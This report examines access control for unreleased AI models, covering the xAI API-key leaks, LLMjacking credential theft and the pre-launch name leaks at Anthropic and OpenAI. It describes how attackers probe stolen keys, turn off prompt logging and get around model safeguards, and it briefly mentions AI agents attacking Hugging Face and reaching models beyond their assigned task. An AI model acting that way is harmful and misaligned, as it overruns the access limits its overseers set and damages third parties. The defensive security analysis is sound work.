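# Access control for unreleased AI models: who may know of them, call them and spend compute on them

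## What it means to discover, call and run an unreleased model

Access control for unreleased AI models is the rules and technical checks that determine who may know about, use and run models that an AI laboratory has not made generally available. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that the leading companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public launch. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before launching it. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which outsiders managed to use in April 2026, had been available inside the company since 24 February. When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, it offered access only to a small set of cybersecurity partners and had no plan to make the model generally available.

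Here, an unreleased model means a model, or a saved training version of one, that its developer has not made generally available. This includes models offered only to selected partners. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines the term a little more narrowly, as models available exclusively or almost exclusively to the organisation that built them. It also distinguishes the term from "internal deployment", because laboratories use many released models internally as well.

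A person or program can hold three separate rights to an unreleased model. *Discovery permission* is the right to learn that the model exists, whether from a name in a menu, a listing, a document or an error message. *Routing permission* is the right to have a request delivered to it. *Compute permission* is the right to use a stated amount of processing on it, for answering requests, evaluation or training. These working labels don't come from a standard. Different systems often check different rights, and sometimes nothing checks one of them, which raises the question of whether one enforced policy should govern all three.

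### One request, from the menu to the bill

Suppose that an engineer at a laboratory opens an internal coding tool and wants to try a new model with the codename Heron. (Heron is an invented name, and the path below is a composite of how hosted model services commonly work. It does not map any one company's machinery.)

The tool fills its menu by fetching a list from the catalogue, the record of models that a system holds and shows to users. The catalogue is the natural place to check discovery permission, because it can look up who is asking and leave Heron out for anyone outside the project. If it instead sends the complete list and the tool merely hides some entries, anyone who inspects the tool's network traffic can read the names. An error message such as "you do not have access to Heron" also confirms that Heron exists, while "no such model" does not. The name can also appear in setup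 guides and bug reports. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparable point about the techniques and design know-how behind AI systems, some of which a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away. A codename reveals far less than a training method does, but it can leak in the same ways, and software can filter a menu much more easily than a conversation.

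The engineer picks Heron and types a prompt. The tool sends the prompt, the model's name and a credential to the gateway, the service that passes requests on to models. A credential is a secret that proves an identity to a system, usually a login token or a key for an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a service. The gateway must authenticate the caller, by establishing whose credential this is, and authorize the request, by deciding whether that person may send requests to Heron. If it only authenticates, anyone with a valid credential can call any model whose name they know, so only the secrecy of the name protects the model. If the server that runs Heron also listens on an internal network address, a caller who knows the address can bypass the gateway.

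The router sits behind the gateway and decides which model receives each request. The name in a request is often an alias, such as "default" or "latest", which the router maps to a model according to load, cost, an experiment or a failure elsewhere. Routing permission therefore has to apply to the model the router finally selects. If the gateway has approved the engineer for "default" and somebody later points "default" at Heron, her request passes every check and still reaches an unreleased model. A second check after the router has chosen would prevent this, but would add one lookup per request.

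A scheduler then assigns processors to run the model. For an ordinary prompt, it finds a running copy of Heron with spare capacity. For an evaluation or a training job, it may reserve many machines for days. Compute permission applies at this stage, usually as a quota, which limits the compute or money that a person or program may spend in a period. Quotas tend to fail because they are too coarse. A team with a large monthly allowance for "research" can spend it all on Heron unless the quota limits that model specifically. The scheduler also accepts jobs that did not come through the gateway, so the gateway's rules don't apply to them. For example, a researcher with an account on the cluster may be able to start a job that loads a saved copy of Heron directly.

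Laboratories do place controls at this layer. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes running research workloads on Kubernetes, a widely used system for placing programs on machines, with role-based rules meant to limit each workload to the privileges it needs. A laboratory can also cut off compute without changing the other rights. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI paused inference (running a model to produce output) with its frontier models in research clusters for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then worked through the workloads one at a time. The pause restricted what the models could run and did not depend on hiding their names.

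Last, a meter counts the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) or processor hours used and charges them to an account. The gateway also writes a line in the audit log, the protected record of who did what to which model, when, and under which permission. A meter doesn't limit use unless the gateway or the scheduler checks the running total before accepting more work. It also identifies only the account charged. If forty people use the coding tool through one shared service account, the bill shows the tool but not which of them called Heron. A cost report with a line for Heron also reveals the model to every manager who receives it.

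### Principals, rules and checks

Computer security has had terms for most of this since the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, defines a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. At a laboratory, the principal may be an employee, a contractor, a customer, a service or an AI agent, meaning a model that takes actions through software tools. The object is what the principal wants to reach, here Heron. A permission is one particular form of allowed access. The tutorial's example separates permission to read from permission to write, and it is just as ordinary for a principal to hold one right over a model and lack another.

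The older vocabulary fits discovery less well. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines a "protected object" as something that users know exists but whose inside they can reach only through the program that manages it. This describes a released model behind an API almost perfectly, but not an unreleased model, whose existence the laboratory may also want to protect. *Zero Trust Architecture*, later guidance from the US standards institute NIST, is more helpful because it applies the principle of least privilege to visibility as well as accessibility. Under this principle, each principal should hold only the rights that its task requires, and NIST includes among those rights the ability to see that a resource exists.

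Administrators commonly write access rules in one of two styles. In role-based control, they define a role, such as "Heron evaluator", attach rights to it and assign people to it. In attribute-based control, as Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it in another NIST guide, the system checks attributes of the requester, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the circumstances against a policy. A rule might allow an evaluation request to Heron if the requester belongs to the evaluation team, the company manages the laptop and the test period has not ended. In this scheme, discovering an object is an operation, like reading, editing or executing it, so attribute rules can cover permission to discover, call and run a model.

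Rules also handle derived models better than lists of names do. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) notes that some organisations appear to let internal users fine-tune base models (train them further on new data), and that the resulting versions can be difficult to track. If someone fine-tunes Heron and gives the result a new name, a list that includes only Heron will miss it, but a rule covering everything derived from Heron will apply, provided that someone recorded where the new model came from.

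Attribute rules, though, can make it harder to tell who has access. With roles, a security officer can usually list everyone who can reach Heron, but with attributes she may have to run the rules against every account in the company. This matters to laboratories because Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report approximate numbers of employees and contractors at each tier of access to their internal models, and distinguish sending requests through an API from fine-tuning and from access to the model's weights.

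NIST separates two functions in applying access rules. A decision point decides whether a principal may perform an act on a resource. An enforcement point opens, monitors and, if necessary, closes the connection according to that decision. On Heron's path, the gateway is the obvious enforcement point, but the catalogue, router and scheduler can each serve as one, and all of them could query the same decision point.

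Where a laboratory checks access affects how much it can control. NIST gives the example of an airport, where passengers pass through a security checkpoint into a boarding area in which everyone is trusted. The checkpoint cannot apply further rules to anything beyond it. Similarly, if a laboratory's only check is at the gateway, anyone who passes it is trusted with the router, the scheduler and every model behind it. NIST recommends moving the checks closer to the resource and making the zone of assumed trust as small as possible. It counts computing services as resources, along with data, and authorization for one resource does not automatically extend to another. Applied to models, that would mean a fresh decision for Heron even when the engineer already has access to everything else.

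Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a system to check every access to every object for authority. They also advised suspicion of any scheme that saves time by storing the result of an earlier check. Operators of a busy model service have a strong incentive to store these results. Suppose the engineer leaves the Heron project at noon. If the gateway stores approvals for a day, she may still be able to call Heron the next morning. If the scheduler checks permission only when a job starts, an evaluation job she started before she left may hold its processors for a week.

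### Three meanings of "one policy"

People who want one policy over all this can mean quite different things by it.

The simplest arrangement is a *single grant*. A manager approves the engineer for Heron, and she can then see the name, send requests and spend compute. When she leaves, the manager withdraws the approval and she loses all three rights. But some people need only some of these rights. A finance analyst has to see Heron in the budget but doesn't need to send it prompts. A tester in a blind comparison needs her requests delivered to Heron without learning which model produced the answer. Some operations staff start test runs on Heron's servers all day but don't need to ask the model questions of their own. A single grant gives each of them more access than the job requires, which violates the principle of least privilege.

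With a *single decision point*, one service decides each right separately. The catalogue uses it to check whether a principal may know that Heron exists, the router to check whether a request may go to Heron, and the scheduler to check how much processing the principal may use. When the engineer leaves at noon, one change to her record alters all three answers, though each system must check again for the change to take effect. However, a mistake in the shared service affects every system that relies on it, and an outage forces each system to either refuse all work or allow it all unchecked. The service also cannot protect a system that never queries it.

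*Consistent rules* need the least new infrastructure. The catalogue, the gateway and the cluster each keep their own access list, a written policy states what the lists must have in common, and someone compares them from time to time. A fault in one system usually doesn't affect the others. But when the engineer leaves, all three lists have to be edited, perhaps by three teams, and they don't meet the policy until the last edit is complete.

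There is little public evidence about which arrangement laboratories use. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reports that OpenAI built its own tool, AccessManager, to give researchers and developers time-limited, least-privilege access. OpenAI's job advertisement for an *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform* describes one team that builds access management for model weights, customer data and critical systems across several clouds. This suggests shared identity infrastructure, but a shared login system is compatible with all three meanings, and the advertisement doesn't establish that catalogues, routers and schedulers share a single decision point.

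The following sections test these meanings of "discover", "call" and "run" against incidents, company practice and law. The design proposed near the end uses a single decision point with a separate permission for each.

### Using a model and stealing it

The engineer in the example uses a system that contains Heron and never handles the model directly. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security institute RUSI, distinguishes the model, a trained neural network with its architecture and weights, from the system that developers create by building the model into something larger. The weights are the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has a copy of Heron.

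The standard treatment of that danger is *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024), an American research organisation, interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 lines of attack. It argues for concentrating on weights because training a model costs far more than running it. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. An estimate from the same period put the cost of running a model of that generation at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights would need only the processors to run them and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. The laboratory could then no longer control or log the thief's use of the model, or revoke access to it.

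Someone who calls Heron without permission gets much less than someone who steals its weights. The answers come one at a time, through systems that the laboratory still controls and can shut down. RAND therefore left the misuse of legitimate APIs out of its study, while acknowledging that it matters. But unauthorised use is far easier than theft. Frontier weights run to terabytes, which RAND considers a help to defenders because a laboratory can more easily notice or block the copying. A call needs a working credential and a model name, and if the model is good at finding ways to break into other people's computers, a modest number of answers might do real damage.

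RAND's list of attacks includes distillation, in which an attacker collects a model's answers and trains another model to imitate them. Someone with a large enough compute quota can therefore slowly copy a model's behavior through ordinary use, which is a good reason to set a separate quota for each model even where cost is no concern.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that users of the company's products send requests to machines that host the weights, but researchers who develop new models need the weights on the research infrastructure. Permission to use compute for training can therefore bring a researcher within reach of the weights. RAND argues that most uses do not require unrestricted read access to the full weights, so a laboratory can place interfaces that resist copying between users and the weights.

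### Who might get in

Delaney and colleagues organise their framework around threats from insiders (employees and contractors with privileged access) and from AI systems that take harmful actions on their own initiative. They mostly set outsiders aside, arguing that stealing a model in internal use is probably no easier than stealing one in public use. That seems fair for theft, but it does not apply to use. Anyone can buy access to a public model, so an outsider who gets a request through to an unreleased one gains access they could not have bought.

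Employees can do harm through carelessness, such as pasting a key into public code or pointing an alias at the wrong model. They can also do it deliberately, by using valid access for unapproved purposes. Access checks do little to stop deliberate misuse, because the employee has permission to make each request. Narrow permissions limit what such an employee can do, and a log that identifies people helps investigators afterwards. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about many things, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

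AI agents often act under somebody else's name. NIST's guidance treats applications and other non-human entities as subjects that request access. But if an agent runs on the credential of the engineer who started it, the log shows the engineer, and the agent can reach whatever she can reach, including models unrelated to the task. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues, defines privileged access as an internal group's "capability and permission" to use a system before external deployment. An agent that tries every address it can find may well discover a model that it can call but that nobody gave it permission to use. The paper also recognizes that access can arise by accident or by force, through people or through agents.

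Contractors often work in a vendor environment, the systems through which they reach a laboratory's models. The laboratory's rules take effect there only to the extent that the vendor enforces them. When a contractor's employee leaves, the vendor knows first, and the laboratory may learn of it much later.

An outsider with no relationship to the laboratory starts with no credential and perhaps without the model's name, and has to guess, probe or persuade. A leaked credential changes this, because the gateway cannot distinguish its new holder from the person who lost it. RAND lists the exploitation of exposed credentials among its routes of attack. How much the holder gains depends on what the credential opens. A stolen key with a small quota and access to one released model causes a nuisance and an unexpected bill, but if the gateway accepts the key for any model its holder can name, a stranger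 who knows Heron's name can call it.

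## Leaked and stolen keys at xAI and on cloud platforms

In 2025, a stranger with a leaked API key could have reached unreleased models at xAI, the company behind the Grok chatbot, without having to guess their names. A member of xAI's technical staff had left the key in code on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for exposed secrets, sent the employee an automated alert on 2 March. The key still worked almost two months later, when Philippe Caturegli, of the security consultancy Seralys, wrote on LinkedIn that he had found an xAI key in a public repository. His post brought the leak back to GitGuardian's attention.

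On 30 April GitGuardian alerted xAI's security team directly. According to the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2025), xAI told GitGuardian to report the matter through its bug bounty program, which takes reports of flaws from outsiders. A few hours later the repository disappeared from GitHub. Neither xAI nor the employee responded to KrebsOnSecurity's requests for comment.

GitGuardian found that the key gave access to at least 60 fine-tuned or private models. The account could use public models such as "grok-2-1212", as well as what appeared to be an unreleased model ("grok-2.5V"), a development model ("research-grok-2p5v-1018") and private models called "tweet-rejector" and "grok-spacex-2024-11-04". Eric Fourrier of GitGuardian thought xAI had fine-tuned some of the models on data from SpaceX and others on data from Tesla, two of Elon Musk's other companies.

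The model names alone disclosed some of xAI's projects, even to someone who never sent a prompt. Anyone who read "grok-spacex-2024-11-04" could infer that xAI had made a version of Grok for SpaceX or from its data, and probably when. "Tweet-rejector" suggests a filter for social media posts. Disabling the key could not make these names secret again.

It is much less clear what anyone did with the key. KrebsOnSecurity wrote that the key could have let anyone query the private models, but reported no case of an attacker doing so. GitGuardian confirmed that the key was valid and checked what the account could reach, then stopped investigating and notified xAI. GitGuardian's marketing chief warned that an attacker might tamper with the models or plant code in xAI's software. Caturegli saw no indication that the key exposed government or user data, though he thought the private models might reveal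 details of the proprietary data behind them.

xAI's own logs might settle the question. They would take some work to read, because the key let its holder call the API under the employee's identity. A stranger's requests would carry the same name as the employee's, and an investigator would have to separate them by time, network address or content.

A second key leaked that summer. On 13 July 2025 an employee of the US government's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) uploaded a script to GitHub with an xAI key inside it. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported the next day that this key opened at least 52 models, the newest of them created on 9 July. Caturegli emailed the employee and the repository soon came down, but the key was still working when the article appeared. The site again reported no misuse. CPO Magazine's *Controversial DOGE Employee Inadvertently Published API Key* describes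 the models as under development, which may overstate the case, since the first key had opened public models as well as private ones. (The July article also calls the first leaker a DOGE employee. The site's report from May, which identifies an xAI staff member, seems the safer guide.)

The article does not establish when or why xAI issued a government employee a key to 52 models. He had worked for several of Musk's companies before joining the government. If xAI issued the key for government work, it covered surprisingly many models, and if it dated from an earlier job, it should have stopped working when he left.

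In both cases the file was deleted while the key was still valid, or at least before anyone reported that xAI had disabled it. Deleting the file stops new people from finding the key there, but anyone who already copied it can keep using it. Only xAI could revoke the first key, but the 2 March alert went to the person who had leaked it.

### Running models on other people's accounts

Criminals routinely exploit keys like these in what security researchers call LLMjacking, the use of stolen credentials to run large language models at somebody else's expense. The victims are mostly companies that rent released models from a cloud provider, so the cases are weak evidence about who would target an unreleased model, though much better evidence about how people find, test and use stolen credentials.

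The term "LLMjacking" comes from Sysdig, a cloud security company. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024) describes attackers who broke into a system running outdated web software, took its cloud credentials and tried to use Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock. Their tools could check credentials for ten AI services. Sysdig also found signs of a reverse proxy, a relay that lets paying customers use a pool of stolen accounts without seeing the keys.

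Brucato estimated that such an attack could cost a victim $46,080 a day. This worst case assumed that the attacker used Claude 2 nonstop in four of Amazon's regions at once, at the initial quota of 500,000 tokens a minute in each. Claude 2 cost $0.008 per thousand input tokens and $0.024 per thousand output tokens, which Brucato averaged to $0.016. At that price, usage in each region would cost $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. The average assumes equal amounts of input and output. The daily total would be $23,040 with input alone and $69,120 with output alone. The quota capped the loss in this calculation, but far above the level most customers would choose.

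Four months later, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day for a newer and more expensive model, Claude 3 Opus. Sysdig also counted more than 85,000 requests to Bedrock by attackers, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July 2024. About 95% of the prompts it recorded involved role-play, much of it sexual. One user appeared to be a student at a Russian university getting help with a project on chatbots. Users like these want cheap access to a good model, and a released one is enough for them.

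By then attackers had also begun to switch on models that the victim had never enabled. Sysdig concluded that customers should not assume a disabled model is protected. Likewise, leaving an unreleased model switched off for an account inside a laboratory protects very little if the account's credential can change its settings.

Stolen access can cause harm besides charges to the customer. In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that people were using its customers' keys to generate illicit content through its Azure OpenAI Service, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. Microsoft sued ten unidentified defendants in a Virginia federal court, which let it seize a website the group relied on. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) gives the filing date as 19 December.

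Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) then named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and called the network Storm-2139. Microsoft alleges that its members collected customer credentials exposed in public sources, altered the services to get around their safeguards and resold the access. Buyers used the access to make sexual images of celebrities without their consent. In its proposed amended complaint, Microsoft also alleges that one defendant had both a relay built for Google's cloud and what appeared to be stolen Google keys. A provider that revokes its own keys may therefore leave much of a resale business running. A lawsuit can close a marketplace, but Microsoft filed this one almost five months after noticing the misuse, which is far too slow to contain a stolen key.

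Reported losses have since grown. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on 2 November, draws on incidents handled by Mandiant, its security business. Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* quotes the report's figures of more than $100,000 in charges in a single day and totals of up to $1 million at some organisations before they cut off the attackers. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes an attacker who supplied stolen keys to Jet Night, a resale service that sells unlimited access for around $60 a month. The attacker made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim owing nearly $1 million.

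Other companies report similar sums. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, handled cases in which attackers added exposed credentials to a resale service within minutes and ran up nearly a million dollars in charges. Okta, which sells identity management, lists three recent losses of nearly $1 million, $600,000 and $25,000. IBM's *LLMjacking* mentions a startup whose bill rose from $180 a month to $82,000 in two days.

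These cases don't establish a typical loss. They are striking examples chosen by companies that mostly sell protection against such attacks, and some of the figures close to $1 million may refer to the same victim. Thieves can start using a key within minutes, so the two months at xAI seem very long.

### Testing a key before using it

Attackers usually check what an account can use before they spend much on it. In the 2024 case, Brucato explains, their tools did this by sending only requests that were bound to fail and reading the errors. An error about the request's format meant that the account could use the model, while an access error meant that it could not. The attackers also checked whether the account kept records of prompts and answers. Help Net Security reports that in one of the 2026 cases, a group tested keys from public GitHub repositories with requests too small to set off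 the victims' alerts.

This makes failed and refused calls valuable evidence. A failed call generally costs nothing, so a meter that counts tokens or a log that records only successful requests will miss it. Amazon's activity log recorded the failed calls, and Sysdig published a detection rule for them. For every refused call, a laboratory's log should record the credential, the model requested and the reason for the refusal. One refused call to Heron, the invented unreleased model from the earlier example, probably means somebody copied an old configuration file. If one key tries twenty codenames in a minute, the security team should find out who is using it.

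The gateway can return "no such model" to the caller while logging that the caller requested a real model without permission. It must check permission before it checks the request's format. Otherwise, a badly formed request still reveals which names are real.

Sysdig also saw some attackers turn off the logging of prompts and answers. A separate activity log kept running, so the victim could still see which models the attackers had called, but not what they had asked. Sysdig found another problem after Amazon introduced a second way of calling the same models. The existing permission covered both methods, but calls made through the new one were logged under a different name, so a detection rule written for the old name would miss them. Attackers had started using the new method within 30 days. A laboratory that adds a second route to Heron could make the same mistake if its policy covers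 both routes but it monitors only one.

### What a stolen key could cost

An example with invented prices shows how much the safeguards matter. Suppose Heron costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, and a typical request uses 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. The input costs 5 cents and the output 2.5 cents, so each request costs 7.5 cents. An engineer who sends 200 requests a day spends $15.

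A thief copies her key and sends 1,000 such requests a minute, which costs $75 a minute or $4,500 an hour. (This is roughly the pace of the Jet Night attacker, whose calls cost far more each.)

| Safeguard | When the spending stops | Charges by the thief |
|---|---|---|
| None, and staff notice after a night | 8 hours | $36,000 |
| The key expires an hour after the theft | 1 hour | $4,500 |
| An alert at $500, and staff disable the key 20 minutes later | About 27 minutes | $2,000 |
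| A hard limit of $50 a day on the key | 40 seconds | $50 |

The daily limit is probably the best choice for a company worried about its bill, but it would not stop a thief who wants to study Heron, has no interest in reselling it, and spends only $30 a day. Together with the engineer's $15, that stays under the limit. Over 59 days, the time between GitGuardian's two alerts to xAI, he would collect 23,600 answers from a model that nobody outside the laboratory should be able to use, and the laboratory would be charged $1,770. Crystal Morin of Sysdig says in IT Brew's *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?* that attackers who avoid very heavy use may go unnoticed.

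Spending is therefore a poor measure of harm for an unreleased model. With the fast thief, the one-hour expiry cost $4,450 more than the daily limit, but it would have stopped the slow thief on the first day, after a handful of answers.

### Limiting what a key can do

A key's scope is the set of actions it permits. A narrower scope would have been the most important safeguard at xAI, because a key restricted to the one or two models the employee needed would not have given access to 60. In IT Brew's article, Dan Moore of the identity company FusionAuth similarly recommends granting access to a specific model for a limited time. Scope should also cover the list of models the API returns, because a key that can call only one model but list all of them still reveals their names.

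Administrative powers need separate keys. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes attackers who used stolen access to create more keys and enable new services. One attacker kept creating and deleting short-lived service accounts to get around rate limits. A quota on each account doesn't stop someone who can create new accounts, so the laboratory also needs a limit on the whole model or project. Unit 42 warns that a stolen developer account may also let the thief remove billing limits and turn off alerts.

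The limits on a key also depend on the software that enforces them. Google's investigators found an attacker who had exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, a widely used gateway for AI models, to turn ordinary keys into administrator credentials. Every narrow permission behind the gateway stopped restricting access at once, which is a risk of putting all access decisions in one service.

Short key lifetimes limit the damage when nobody notices a leak. If the first xAI key had expired after a day, it would have been useless long before Caturegli found it. But programs usually request new short-lived keys automatically, so an attacker who controls the machine making the requests, or steals the credential that authorises them, can keep getting new keys. A short lifetime also gives little protection in the first few minutes after a leak, when a resale service may already be using the key.

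A laboratory can also bind a key to a workload, meaning a particular program or machine. Anyone who holds an ordinary API key can use it, but a caller with a bound key must also prove that the request comes from that workload, for instance with a certificate stored on the machine. Unit 42 recommends tying AI traffic to verified machine identities and restricting the networks from which credentials work. Either measure should have made a key copied from GitHub useless on a stranger's laptop. These measures do little against an intruder who is already on the right machine, and they inconvenience researchers who move between laptops and clusters, which is presumably one reason plain keys are still used.

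Automatic revocation shortens the delay between the alert and the response. When a scanner finds a key in public code, it can notify the company that issued the key, whose systems then disable it without waiting for the employee. At xAI, this could have ended the exposure on or about 2 March. The main objection is that revocation may break a program in daily use that depends on the key. A broken internal tool seems acceptable when the key gives access to unreleased models. Revocation also has to cover anything the thief created before the key was disabled. Help Net Security mentions intruders who set up backdoor accounts, one of them disguised as a tool for reducing bills. Those accounts would keep working after the original key was disabled, as would an approval that the gateway had stored from an earlier check.

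Spending alerts come later in the sequence because they are triggered only after money has been spent. An alert notifies staff of unusual use, while a limit blocks further work. Both depend on timely figures, but many providers tally usage and bill at the end of a cycle. If the meter in the example ran an hour behind, the thief could spend another $4,500 before the alert arrived. Limits can also fail, as IBM notes that some attackers have exceeded usage caps. Comparing the compute records with the gateway's log would help catch use that the alerts miss.

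### One credential with all three permissions

The first xAI key carried all three permissions, so its holder could learn the names of private models, send them requests and use xAI's compute to run them. The published accounts do not mention a spending limit, though there may have been one. They also do not describe xAI's access policy. The key would have given the same access whether a single grant covered everything or xAI's systems checked each right separately and the employee happened to have them all.

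The main advantage of this simple unified arrangement was that disabling one credential would have ended both the calls and the compute use, but nobody disabled it for two months. Meanwhile, anyone who found the key could see the list of model names and use the models without a second credential. Three separate keys would have been more trouble for the employee, but a leak of one would have exposed less.

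A single decision point would not have fixed this by itself. It would have matched the valid key to the employee and approved each request, because the employee was entitled to make it. The service can enforce only the permissions that people have entered, and it can identify a caller only by the credential presented. The same problem arises with a contractor's account.

A laboratory can fix this by having one service decide all access while limiting what each credential can do. An engineer's everyday key could call two named models, list no others and spend up to $50 a day. To use Heron, she would log in again from a managed machine and receive a key that works only for Heron and expires within the hour. Both keys would depend on the same record of her permissions, so the laboratory could still revoke her access with one change. If she pasted the everyday key into public code, whoever found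 it could use only those two models within the daily limit, and the key would not reveal that Heron existed.

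## Model names exposed before launch at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the spring of 2026, outsiders learned of several unreleased models without stealing or finding a key. Anthropic left draft announcements in a file store that anyone could query. OpenAI exposed model names in public code, error messages and a product menu. These were all failures of discovery permission, and users say they could also call one of the models in the menu.

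### Draft announcements in an open file store

On 26 March 2026 Fortune magazine told Anthropic that the public could read close to 3,000 unpublished files linked to its blog. Alexandre Pauwels, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, counted the files while reviewing the material for Fortune. Nolan (2026) explains in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* that Anthropic kept its website's text, images and documents in a content management system, the software used to prepare and publish web pages. The system required no login and made every uploaded file public unless somebody marked it private. Drafts didn't appear on the website, but anyone who knew how to send requests to the system could find and download them.

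Most of the files were old banners and logos. Others described a private retreat for European chief executives, and one image's title mentioned an employee's parental leave. The files also included two versions of a post announcing a new model. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), they differed only in the name, "Mythos" in one and "Capybara" in the other, and whoever made the Capybara version had forgotten to change the subtitle.

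Besides giving the model's name, the drafts placed it above Opus, until then Anthropic's most powerful line, and claimed that it was far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. They described a slow release, starting with a few customers who would test it for cybersecurity, and said that the model was very expensive to run. A competitor could learn what Anthropic planned to sell, who would get it first and why everyone else would have to wait.

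Anthropic blamed human error in configuring an external tool. It described the documents as early drafts that did not involve its AI systems, customer data or security architecture. The known cost is that the company lost control of its announcement: it had to confirm that it was testing the model 12 days before it introduced Claude Mythos Preview. Nolan reports no financial loss. (The next section covers the outsiders who used the model in April.)

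A single decision point for models would probably not have prevented this leak. The content system stored text about Mythos but never handled the model, so nobody would have thought to connect it to a service that controls access to models. The remedy is to make new files private by default, so that if someone forgets to change the setting, a blog post is only delayed. Nolan recalls that Apple made a similar mistake in 2018, when it listed the names of new iPhones in a public index of its website hours before the launch. She adds that AI coding tools now make such files easier to find, because they can crawl a site and recognise patterns in its file names.

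### GPT-5.4 in public code and error messages

OpenAI develops parts of Codex, its AI coding tool, in public. OpenAI's *Codex App Server* explains that the interface connecting Codex to programs such as code editors is open source. Anyone can therefore read its code, including changes that engineers have proposed but not yet adopted.

On 27 February 2026 an OpenAI engineer proposed letting Codex send full-resolution images to sufficiently new models. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reports that the draft set the cutoff at "GPT-5.4 or newer", although OpenAI had not announced a GPT-5.4. Readers immediately posted screenshots. Within hours the cutoff had been changed to "gpt-5.3-codex or newer", a model already on sale. AIScroll's *OpenAI's Next Model GPT-5.4 Launch Imminent*, a weaker source, counts seven rewrites of the proposal's history over five hours. It also reports that a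 second proposal, on 2 March, mentioned a fast mode for GPT-5.4 for up to three hours. Hawthorne's (2026) *Add under-development original-resolution view_image support* gives the cutoff as gpt-5.3-codex in the version added to the code on 3 March.

Rewriting the history could not erase the screenshots, and it probably also confirmed the name, since people rarely put that much effort into removing a typing error. OpenAI could have kept model names out of the public code by having the code query the server to check whether a model accepts full-resolution images.

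An error message revealed more detail on the evening of 2 March, when Codex blocked a request from the journalist Corey Noles on cybersecurity grounds. *OpenAI Accidentally Leaks GPT-5.4 (And We Tested It)* (Noles, 2026) reports that the error referred to a model called "gpt-5.4-ab-arm1-1020-1p-codexswic-ev3". Other users reported nearly identical strings. Noles took the string for an internal deployment name, in which "ab" marked a test group, "arm1" the hardware and "ev3" the third variant of an experiment. These are guesses, but internal names often do record how a company runs and tests a model. An error should show only the name of the model that the user selected, and the internal name should be recorded in the log.

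Noles couldn't tell whether GPT-5.4 had been answering him. Codex seemed much faster and more thorough, but he admitted this might be a placebo effect. An OpenAI employee posted a screenshot showing GPT-5.4 in the Codex menu, then deleted it. Another user claimed to have seen "alpha-gpt-5.4" in a public list of models, but PiunikaWeb could not corroborate the claim.

OpenAI seems to have lost little apart from some surprise and a few hours of engineers' time. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 amid a shift to rapid-fire AI updates*, puts the debut of GPT-5.4 six weeks before 23 April, so the name leaked at most about two weeks early. Anyone could also have guessed that a GPT-5.4 would follow GPT-5.3, but the leak revealed that the model already existed and that OpenAI was preparing Codex for it.

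A version number reveals very little about a model. After "GPT-5.6" appeared in a Codex log, Vaughan (2026) warned developers in *GPT-5.6 Canary Signals and Codex CLI Readiness* that the entry was only a name. He had low confidence in the rumours that followed, including one that the model had a context window of 1.5 million tokens.

### GPT-5.5 in the Codex menu

Around 22 April 2026, Codex users found unreleased models in the model menu. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that some Pro users saw GPT-5.5, "oai-2.1", "arcanine" and several versions of "glacier-alpha". Universe of AI, a newsletter, claims that GPT-5.5 appeared as the default for all free and paid users. The two accounts agree on most of the names and on how quickly they disappeared, but it is unclear how many people saw them. Windows Report's *GPT-5.5 Release Date Looks Set for Today* (2026) gives the same account but relies on PiunikaWeb,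 so it isn't independent confirmation.

Screenshots show that users could see the names, but only users' own reports indicate that they could also call the models. One developer said GPT-5.5 took three minutes to fix a problem that had held them up for four hours. Others said it was faster and used fewer tokens, and one had it design a web page before the menu changed back. All these reports concern GPT-5.5, and PiunikaWeb mentions nobody who got an answer from arcanine or glacier-alpha.

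The reports are plausible, because OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 on 23 April and was presumably already running it. They aren't proof, because a menu entry doesn't establish which model answered, and Noles's doubts about GPT-5.4 apply here too. OpenAI's logs could show which model it was, but PiunikaWeb quotes no explanation from the company.

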